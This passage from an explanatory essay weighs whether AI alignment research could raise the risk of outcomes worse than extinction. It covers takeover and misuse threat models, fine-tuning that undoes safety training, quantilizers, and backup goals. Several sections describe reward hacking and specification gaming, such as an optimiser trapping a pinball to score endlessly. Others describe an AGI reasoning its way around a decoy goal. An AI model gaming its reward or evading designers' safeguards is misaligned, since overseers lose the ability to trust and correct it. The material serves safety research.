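One argument against the optimists, called "bottlenecking", is that safety measures can only be so reliable because they depend on fallible people, rules and devices. But this limit makes failure certain only if the danger never ends. In the table, an AI whose annual chance of failure never drops below 1% while the danger lasts has an 83% chance of never failing.

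Another answer, the "perfection barrier", is that safety, unlike destruction, requires precision. Cappelen and colleagues also compare this to darts, where hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target. In the dart model described earlier, a player aiming at the centre would hit such a bullseye at least a tenth as often as they hit the board. But the effort needed to improve the player's aim could still grow by much more than a factor of ten.

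According to the "equilibrium fluctuation" argument, even if the powers to protect and to harm grow at the same rate, chance will sometimes put the power to harm ahead. This needs to happen only once to cause a disaster, and the later it happens, the worse the disaster will be, because the power to harm will have grown. The argument is a reply to the hope that more capable AI will also be better at safety work.

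Whether this is right depends on how fast the chance of failure falls and how fast the potential harm grows. If the annual chance of failure starts at 10% and halves every year, the AI has only about a 19% chance of ever failing, although no single year is perfectly safe. But if the harm a failure would cause starts at 1 and doubles every year, each year adds at least 0.08 to expected harm, and the total grows without limit. If the chance of failure instead fell by two-thirds every year while the harm still doubled, the total would stay below 0.3. Nobody knows either rate for AI, so the three answers weaken the case for optimism but don't refute it.

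Mitigators accept that failure will come but hope to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation depends on the same fallible people and devices, and that undoing damage takes even more precision than preventing it. Mitigation might also spread out the times at which failures happen. Suppose the harm from a failure equals the square of the year in which it happens. A failure certain to come in year 5 does 25 units of harm, while one equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9 does 41 on average, although the average year is the same.

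They allow an exception for measures that both prevent and soften a fall. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, and she could also grab one on the way down. She might then fall from a greater height yet be hurt less, so the getting-worse premise would no longer hold.

Holists agree that safety work makes the first failure worse, but think it can still make the future better overall. In one example, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it raises the death toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000 but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000. This example contradicts the part of the getting-worse premise that says a worse first failure means a worse world. Cappelen and colleagues say that holists reject the comparison premise, but the example is consistent with that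 premise.

They reply that nobody can be that sure of what will happen with AI. The attack on the village might lead the town to protect itself. Safety work might also make AI look like a better investment, which would speed up AI progress and bring the final disaster sooner. They concede that the overall effect is complicated in such cases, so the argument no longer clearly counts against safety work.

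Another holist reply is that people learn from failures, and may learn more from a serious one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if giving the climber chalk is wrong on one climb, it is wrong on every climb, unless a fall would be so shocking that nobody ever climbed again. They find this hope somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

*AI Survival Stories* discusses how an accident might persuade governments to ban more powerful AI, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. Larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. Even a high death toll doesn't guarantee a ban, since car crashes kill over a million people a year and cars are still legal. An early failure could be useful if a small accident would be enough to bring about a ban, but if only a large one would do, postponing the first failure could make a ban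 more likely.

None of this makes it acceptable to let an accident happen. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues distinguish using an accident to win support for a ban from causing or allowing one. They say people allow an accident, in the morally relevant sense, when others would normally expect them to help and they know they could have prevented it. A safety researcher who held back a working safeguard so that an AI would fail early seems to meet both conditions. The climb argument considers only consequences, so it doesn't address this objection.

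The published critics were responding to *AI Survival Stories*, which reuses bottlenecking and the other two ideas, not to the climb argument. One critic, the philosopher Leonard Dung, objected that a list of survival stories may be incomplete, so estimates based on it give only an upper limit on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt they have missed much. For the climb argument, any missing story would be another way for the danger to end.

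The climb argument got a mixed reception on LessWrong. One reader of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues asked whether the argument assumed its conclusion. Another, who had proposed alignment methods, thought those methods were vulnerable to the argument, but added that developers seem to be rushing ahead even though they lack promising methods. If that is right, the comparison premise is in doubt, because developers may build equally powerful AI without such methods.

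### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

The climb argument concerns AI that fails, but AI that does exactly what someone wants can also cause a catastrophe, as in Gloor's category of controlled AI gone bad. *Misalignment or misuse?*, by the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, examines how the two dangers are related. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while an aligned one might help a dictator or a small group take it. Misuse usually requires some degree of alignment, because a person can carry out a long plan with an AI only if the AI reliably follows the plan.

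Only those outside the group an AGI serves are at risk, so this trade-off would disappear if the group included every being whose interests matter morally. But other people can use the same alignment methods to change whose goals the AI serves. Developers often train models with human ratings of their answers, and someone with enough access could repeat the process with different ratings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a small amount of further training can undo a model's safety training. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets anyone with the skill and equipment try this.

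The risk also depends on whether an AI's goals change when its users' goals do. Suppose a well-meaning ruler becomes cruel after an AI is built. An AI with static alignment keeps its original goals and may refuse to help with the cruelty, while one with dynamic alignment adopts the ruler's new goals. Dynamic alignment therefore leaves more room for misuse, but static alignment can become misalignment as people's goals change. An AGI with a stable goal of resisting misuse might be hard to abuse, but it would also be hard for well-meaning people to correct.

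Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that partial alignment could bring "the worst of both worlds". An AI might be obedient enough for one person to cause a catastrophe with it, but not reliable enough to rule out a takeover. To include this in the three-outcome model, we can replace near misses with catastrophic misuse, give a takeover the same disvalue as extinction, and let m be the disvalue of misuse. The probabilities in this table are invented.

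| Alignment | Takeover / misuse / good | Expected disvalue if m = 1 | If m = 3 | If m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 80% / 0% / 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Partial | 75% / 15% / 10% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Nearly complete | 10% / 20% / 70% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

In this model, expected disvalue rises and then falls as alignment improves, even if misuse is no worse than a takeover, because partial alignment adds a risk of misuse before it removes much of the risk of takeover. If m is above 3.5, nearly complete alignment is worse than very little alignment. A permanent dictatorship that tortured its opponents, or digital copies of them, could be that bad.

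The shape of this trade-off depends on the numbers chosen. If partial alignment cut the risk of takeover to 40% and still brought a 15% risk of misuse, expected disvalue with m = 1 would fall from 0.8 to 0.55, and there would be no peak. If the risk of misuse kept growing faster than the risk of takeover shrank, expected disvalue would rise throughout. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the direction of the trade-off a contingent empirical question, and argue that some influential alignment methods probably do make catastrophic misuse more likely.

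Current models offer a little evidence for the trade-off. Claude Opus 5.5 has record alignment scores and a low rate of refusing malicious requests in agentic tests. But it is a single model, and its developers may have put less work into refusals. The misuse in such tests is also far less serious than a dictatorship backed by AGI.

Alignment research can be combined with measures that keep the misuse term small. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "bad principal problem", in which malicious people have powerful AI that is aligned with them, and recommends that governments stop such people from developing very capable systems. For a separate "dangerous valley problem", it suggests licences that would let regulators block excessively risky deployments, and tight security around model weights so that reckless people can't steal and deploy an unsafe system.

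Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise expect many social measures, such as slowing a race between developers or requiring outside risk assessments, to reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse. Among technical approaches, they favour work on robustness, which aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it. This work is less directly connected to misuse because it doesn't give anyone a new way to choose the AI's goals. They don't conclude that people should give up on alignment, which may be worth the added risk of misuse.

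### When success itself contains suffering

Jonathan Leighton and David Veldran argue in *The moral blind spot in AI governance* that, even without malicious users, a future that people regard as a success could contain an enormous amount of suffering. Aligning powerful AI with society's current values, they write, "would not amount to genuine moral alignment". In some of their scenarios, AI expands factory farming, spreads the suffering of wild animals, copies lives that contain severe and chronic pain, or creates digital minds that suffer as a by-product of other work. In others, it optimises a measure that ignores suffering, or locks in present practices so that later generations can't improve them.

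The Center for Reducing Suffering found a related gap in AI governance, where animals' interests were systematically missing. The few mentions of animals usually treated them as a resource for people or a component of an ecosystem. This gap also matters for the trade-off between misalignment and misuse, because an AI poses no threat to outsiders only if the group it serves includes every being that matters morally. If rules for AI leave animals out, animals are among the outsiders, and the AI can harm them even if nobody has malicious goals.

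In the three-outcome model, this gives a good outcome its own disvalue, g. If a future has as much happiness as the ideal one, but also a fifth as much suffering as happiness, g is 0.2 for a classical utilitarian. It is 0.8 for someone who gives suffering four times as much weight as happiness. For someone who gives it ten times as much, g is 2, which makes the successful future worse than extinction.

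In the two-dimensional dart model, research at first raises expected disvalue if k is above (9 − g)/8. This threshold is 1.125 when g is zero, as before, and 1.025 when g is 0.8, so even a near miss only slightly worse than extinction would make research raise expected disvalue at first. The table shows how expected disvalue changes as errors shrink from very large to zero.

| k | g | Very large errors | σ = 2 | σ = 1.35 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | No error |
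|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.06 | 2.23 | 1.99 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.23 | 2.59 | 2.58 | 2.14 | 2 |
| 1.45 | 2 | 1 | 1.37 | 1.54 | 1.66 | 1.93 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.80 | 2 |

The harm curve for this route also has no fixed shape. In the first row, harm rises to a peak, then falls well below its starting level. Harm also peaks in the second row, but even perfect alignment leaves the future twice as bad as extinction. In the third, every advance makes things worse, because a near miss is worse than extinction and a success is worse than a near miss. In the last, near misses are mild, so early research helps and later research does harm.

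The last three rows require g to be above 1, which is a strong assumption. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* lists ways a successful future could contain suffering, but doesn't estimate how likely they are or how much suffering they would involve. Factory farming might disappear once people have cheaper ways to produce the same food, unless present practices are already locked in by then.

If g is the problem, making the AI follow its target more accurately can't solve it. Leighton and Veldran instead want governments and developers to assess how AI systems affect suffering, prioritize preventing it, keep responsible humans in control, and cooperate internationally based on compassionate values. In the model, measures like these lower g without necessarily changing how close an AI comes to its target. They could also lower k, if the same neglect of animals or digital minds makes near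 misses worse.

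## Safeguards that make near misses less bad

Most alignment research changes pN, the probability of a near miss. Some proposals instead aim to reduce k, its average disvalue, so that a near miss would be milder if it happened.

In one case of the error model, one near miss in ten is terrible, with a disvalue of 5, and the rest have a disvalue of 0.5, so the average disvalue, k, is 0.95. Halving the share of terrible near misses lowers k to 0.725, while halving their disvalue to 2.5 lowers it to 0.70. Both changes lower k by about the same amount, but only the first reduces the chance of an outcome more than twice as bad as extinction.

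### Keeping the design far from terrible goals

In an Arbital entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that an AGI's design should be far from any design that would produce something worse than extinction. He first considers adding a decoy to the AGI's goal, which would tell it that the worst possible thing is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters on it. If a cosmic ray reversed the goal, the AGI would fill the universe with these papers, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Anyone trying to blackmail the AGI would also threaten to make these papers rather than to torture people.

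Yudkowsky thinks this decoy would fail. The AGI could work out that nobody would make the papers if it didn't object to them so strongly, so it would leave the decoy out of any successor it built. Designers could instead choose a harmless event that would happen occasionally anyway, since deleting the decoy wouldn't prevent the event. But they would have to give the event a low weight, or the AGI would neglect everything else to stop it.

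He prefers not to put a complete description of human values into an early AGI. The AGI would instead carry out limited tasks and avoid any effects its operators hadn't approved. Without that description, it would lack the information needed to work out which states people consider worse than death, so reversing its goal would not lead it to pursue them.

In the error model, this turns terrible near misses into extinctions. If it did so for half of them at σ = 1.35, the chance of extinction would rise from 8% to 12%, but expected disvalue would fall from 0.73 to 0.59.

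Yudkowsky thinks outcomes worse than extinction are a much smaller target, since an AGI would have to single out particular terrible states, so designers can stay well away from them. Designers can't keep the same distance from extinction, because any AGI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if its internal limits failed. He compares this to a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17, where a very similar calculator would give −34 and engineers just try to prevent the error.

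The proposal rules out teaching an early AGI human values in general. The AGI might still learn from labelled examples if death and everything worse than death had the same label, "bad". Arbital readers raised two problems. An AGI trained this way would have no preference between extinction and something worse, and it wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die. Values are also comparative. To learn that somebody values being free of pain, a system has to compare that state with being in pain, so it is hard to see how it could learn what people want without also learning what they dread.

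Current language models learn from human writing, which describes torture as well as happiness. Because this knowledge is already in the models, separation would have to mean keeping it out of their goals.

### Planning for failure

Gloor calls a measure "fail-safe" if it reduces the suffering an AI would cause after attempts to control it had failed. He expects such measures to be easier than full alignment. A utopia requires the right team, the right values, a way to give the AI those values and a sound decision theory, whereas avoiding the worst outcomes may require only some of these.

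One of his proposals is that researchers first solve the problems behind the worst near misses, so that later progress in alignment is less likely to end in one. They could compare methods of giving an AI values by how bad the result would be if each method failed at its weakest point. In the error model, if the share of near misses that were terrible was only 5% from the start, the chance of a terrible outcome would never exceed 3.4%. If the share started at 10% and researchers halved it only after near-miss risk had peaked, that chance would first reach 6.8%.

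Gloor also suggests a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over if the main goal doesn't meet certain safety criteria. People with different values would have to agree on the criteria, and the backup would have to take over in the right circumstances.

Activating the backup by mistake matters more as alignment improves. Suppose the backup has a disvalue of 0.5 and replaces half of the terrible near misses. At σ = 1.35, this lowers expected disvalue by 0.15, and mistakenly replacing every good outcome as well would add back only 0.12. At σ = 0.5, terrible near misses are so rare that replacing half of them lowers expected disvalue by just 0.03, and the backup does more harm than good if it also replaces more than about 7% of good outcomes.

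Two further proposals concern wide misses. Researchers could concentrate on controlling the kinds of AI whose failures would cause the most suffering. Gloor was particularly worried about reinforcement learners, which learn from a reward signal. Like the AI that guards a single paperclip, a reinforcement learner that seized control of its own reward would have plenty of resources left for simulations and other by-products. Developers could also test early systems with "dummy goals" that are easy to program, help measure progress and would be fairly harmless if a system unexpectedly became superintelligent.

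These measures reduce the suffering in extinction outcomes. Because k compares near misses with wide misses, it rises for someone who counts only suffering. Alignment research then looks riskier by comparison, even though no outcome has become worse.

### Choosing from the top 10%

A near miss is also less dangerous if the AI doesn't pursue its flawed goal as far as it can. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises Jessica Taylor's proposal for such an AI, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%. An AI told to reduce cancer rates might score well by making another fatal disease more common, but people would hardly ever do that, so a quantilizer would rarely do it either.

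Choosing from the top 10% makes any action at most ten times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected harm is also at most ten times as high. For the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times. These limits apply whatever the AI's goal is, even a reversed one. If people had a one in a million chance of doing something terrible, a quantilizer with a reversed goal that chose from its top 10% would have at most a one in 100,000 chance of doing it.

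The earlier example, in which an agent wrongly ranks the worst of 1,000 equally likely states as the best, shows the effect of different cut-offs. The figures are for the case where each action leads to one state.

| Share the agent chooses from | Chance of the worst state | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 0.1% | 0.45 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 0.85 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 0.81 |
| Only the best | 100% | 0 |

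A quantilizer gets most of the benefit of the agent's mostly correct values, with a small risk of bringing about the state the agent is wrong about. But the risk builds up over repeated choices. If each choice has a 1% chance of bringing about the worst state, 100 independent choices have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that quantilizers handle badly.

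Taylor's guarantee also depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says quantilizers are appealing because designers only have to trust the distribution as a whole, not any single action. But it asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would choose an acceptable level of risk.

Cross and colleagues see their proofs about catastrophic proxies as a reason to build AI that optimises less, such as quantilizers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AIs with a fixed goal that refers only to outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a capable enough AI of this kind causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount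 leads to valuable outcomes.

The catastrophes that Marklund and colleagues describe, however, are closer to extinction than to SignFlip. The researchers compare the AI's results with those of pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. They note that an AI with a reversed goal could do much worse, but this isn't the kind of catastrophe they mean.

### Alignment and safeguards together

In 2023 Gloor argued that a package of measures could aim at successful alignment and still lower s-risk on net. To illustrate what the package would have to achieve, suppose in the error model that one near miss in ten is terrible without the safeguard, and that the safeguard cuts this to one in twenty.

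| | Extinction | Good | Terrible near miss | Expected disvalue, if terrible is 5 | Expected disvalue, if terrible is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 3 | 61% | 5% | 3.4% | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| σ = 1.35 | 8% | 24% | 6.8% | 0.73 | 1.06 |
| σ = 1.35 with safeguard | 8% | 24% | 3.4% | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| σ = 2 with safeguard | 32% | 12% | 2.8% | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Alignment research alone doubles the chance of a terrible near miss. Adding the safeguard brings that chance back to its starting level of 3.4% and keeps the large fall in extinction risk. To bring the chance below 3.4%, the research and safeguard together would have to cut the share of near misses that are terrible by more than half. In general, that share has to fall by a larger factor than the chance of a near miss rises.

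If a terrible near miss has a disvalue of 10, the safeguard lowers k from 1.45 to 0.975. This is below the threshold of 1.125, so with the safeguard in place from the start, alignment research would no longer raise expected disvalue at any stage.

No package could make a terrible near miss less likely than it would be without any alignment work, but Gloor compares the outcome with a world in which companies try to align their systems anyway. If their efforts alone brought σ to 1.35, adding the safeguard would cut the chance of a terrible near miss from 6.8% to 3.4%.

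Safeguards may also take time and money from alignment. The last row of the table shows a field that developed the safeguard but reduced σ only to 2. If a terrible near miss has a disvalue of 5, expected disvalue is 0.73, the same as at σ = 1.35 without the safeguard. With the safeguard, a terrible near miss is less than half as likely, but extinction is about four times as likely. Someone who cares only about expected disvalue would be indifferent, while someone who gives extra weight to outcomes worse than extinction would choose the safeguard.

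### Adoption, shared failures and scale

A safeguard helps only if the people who build the decisive AI use it. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a race gives developers a reason to neglect measures that prevent unlikely disasters but don't improve a system's ordinary performance. Quantilizers could even reduce performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says they are unlikely to be cost-effective, because they would restrict all of an AI's planning and actions. Adoption is also a problem for separation, since Anthropic already trains its models on a broad description of good values. Gloor thought backup goals would be easiest to introduce among researchers who already worry about near misses, and harder in projects that pay little attention to safety.

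The error that produces a near miss could also disable the safeguard. In OpenAI's accident with GPT-2, for example, the bug also reversed the penalty meant to restrain the model. A backup goal stored in the same system as the main goal could fail in the same way.

These weaknesses multiply. Suppose builders have an 80% chance of adopting a safeguard, and the safeguard has an 80% chance of surviving the original error and then an 80% chance of preventing a terrible outcome. It would prevent only about 51% of terrible near misses. In the example, that is barely enough to bring the chance of a terrible near miss back down to 3.4%.

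Limiting optimisation doesn't correct the goal either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that optimising less strongly for an unreliable reward signal doesn't make the signal reliable, and recommends combining such limits with changes to the reward.

Researchers have tested related methods on current language models. A common technique is to have a model write several answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. If the model writes too many, the top answer may score well because of a flaw in the reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces an algorithm for setting how strongly to favor high-scoring answers. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm reduced this problem with little extra computation.

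Tests of quantilizers themselves used much simpler systems. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) used three small simulated tasks, and an ordinary optimiser exploited a flawed score in each. In a pinball game, for example, it trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than the optimisers in all three tasks, but somewhat worse than plain imitation of the human players in two of them. One of those two was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

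Carey also found that the guarantee requires a limit on how much good an action can do beyond what the score measures. Suppose half of all human actions have an unmeasured benefit of 1,000 and the other half do unmeasured harm of 1,000. The average unmeasured effect is zero, but if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% will take only harmful actions. The condition would be hard to meet for an AI whose choices affected whole galaxies, because it could do enormous good or harm that its designers hadn't thought to measure.
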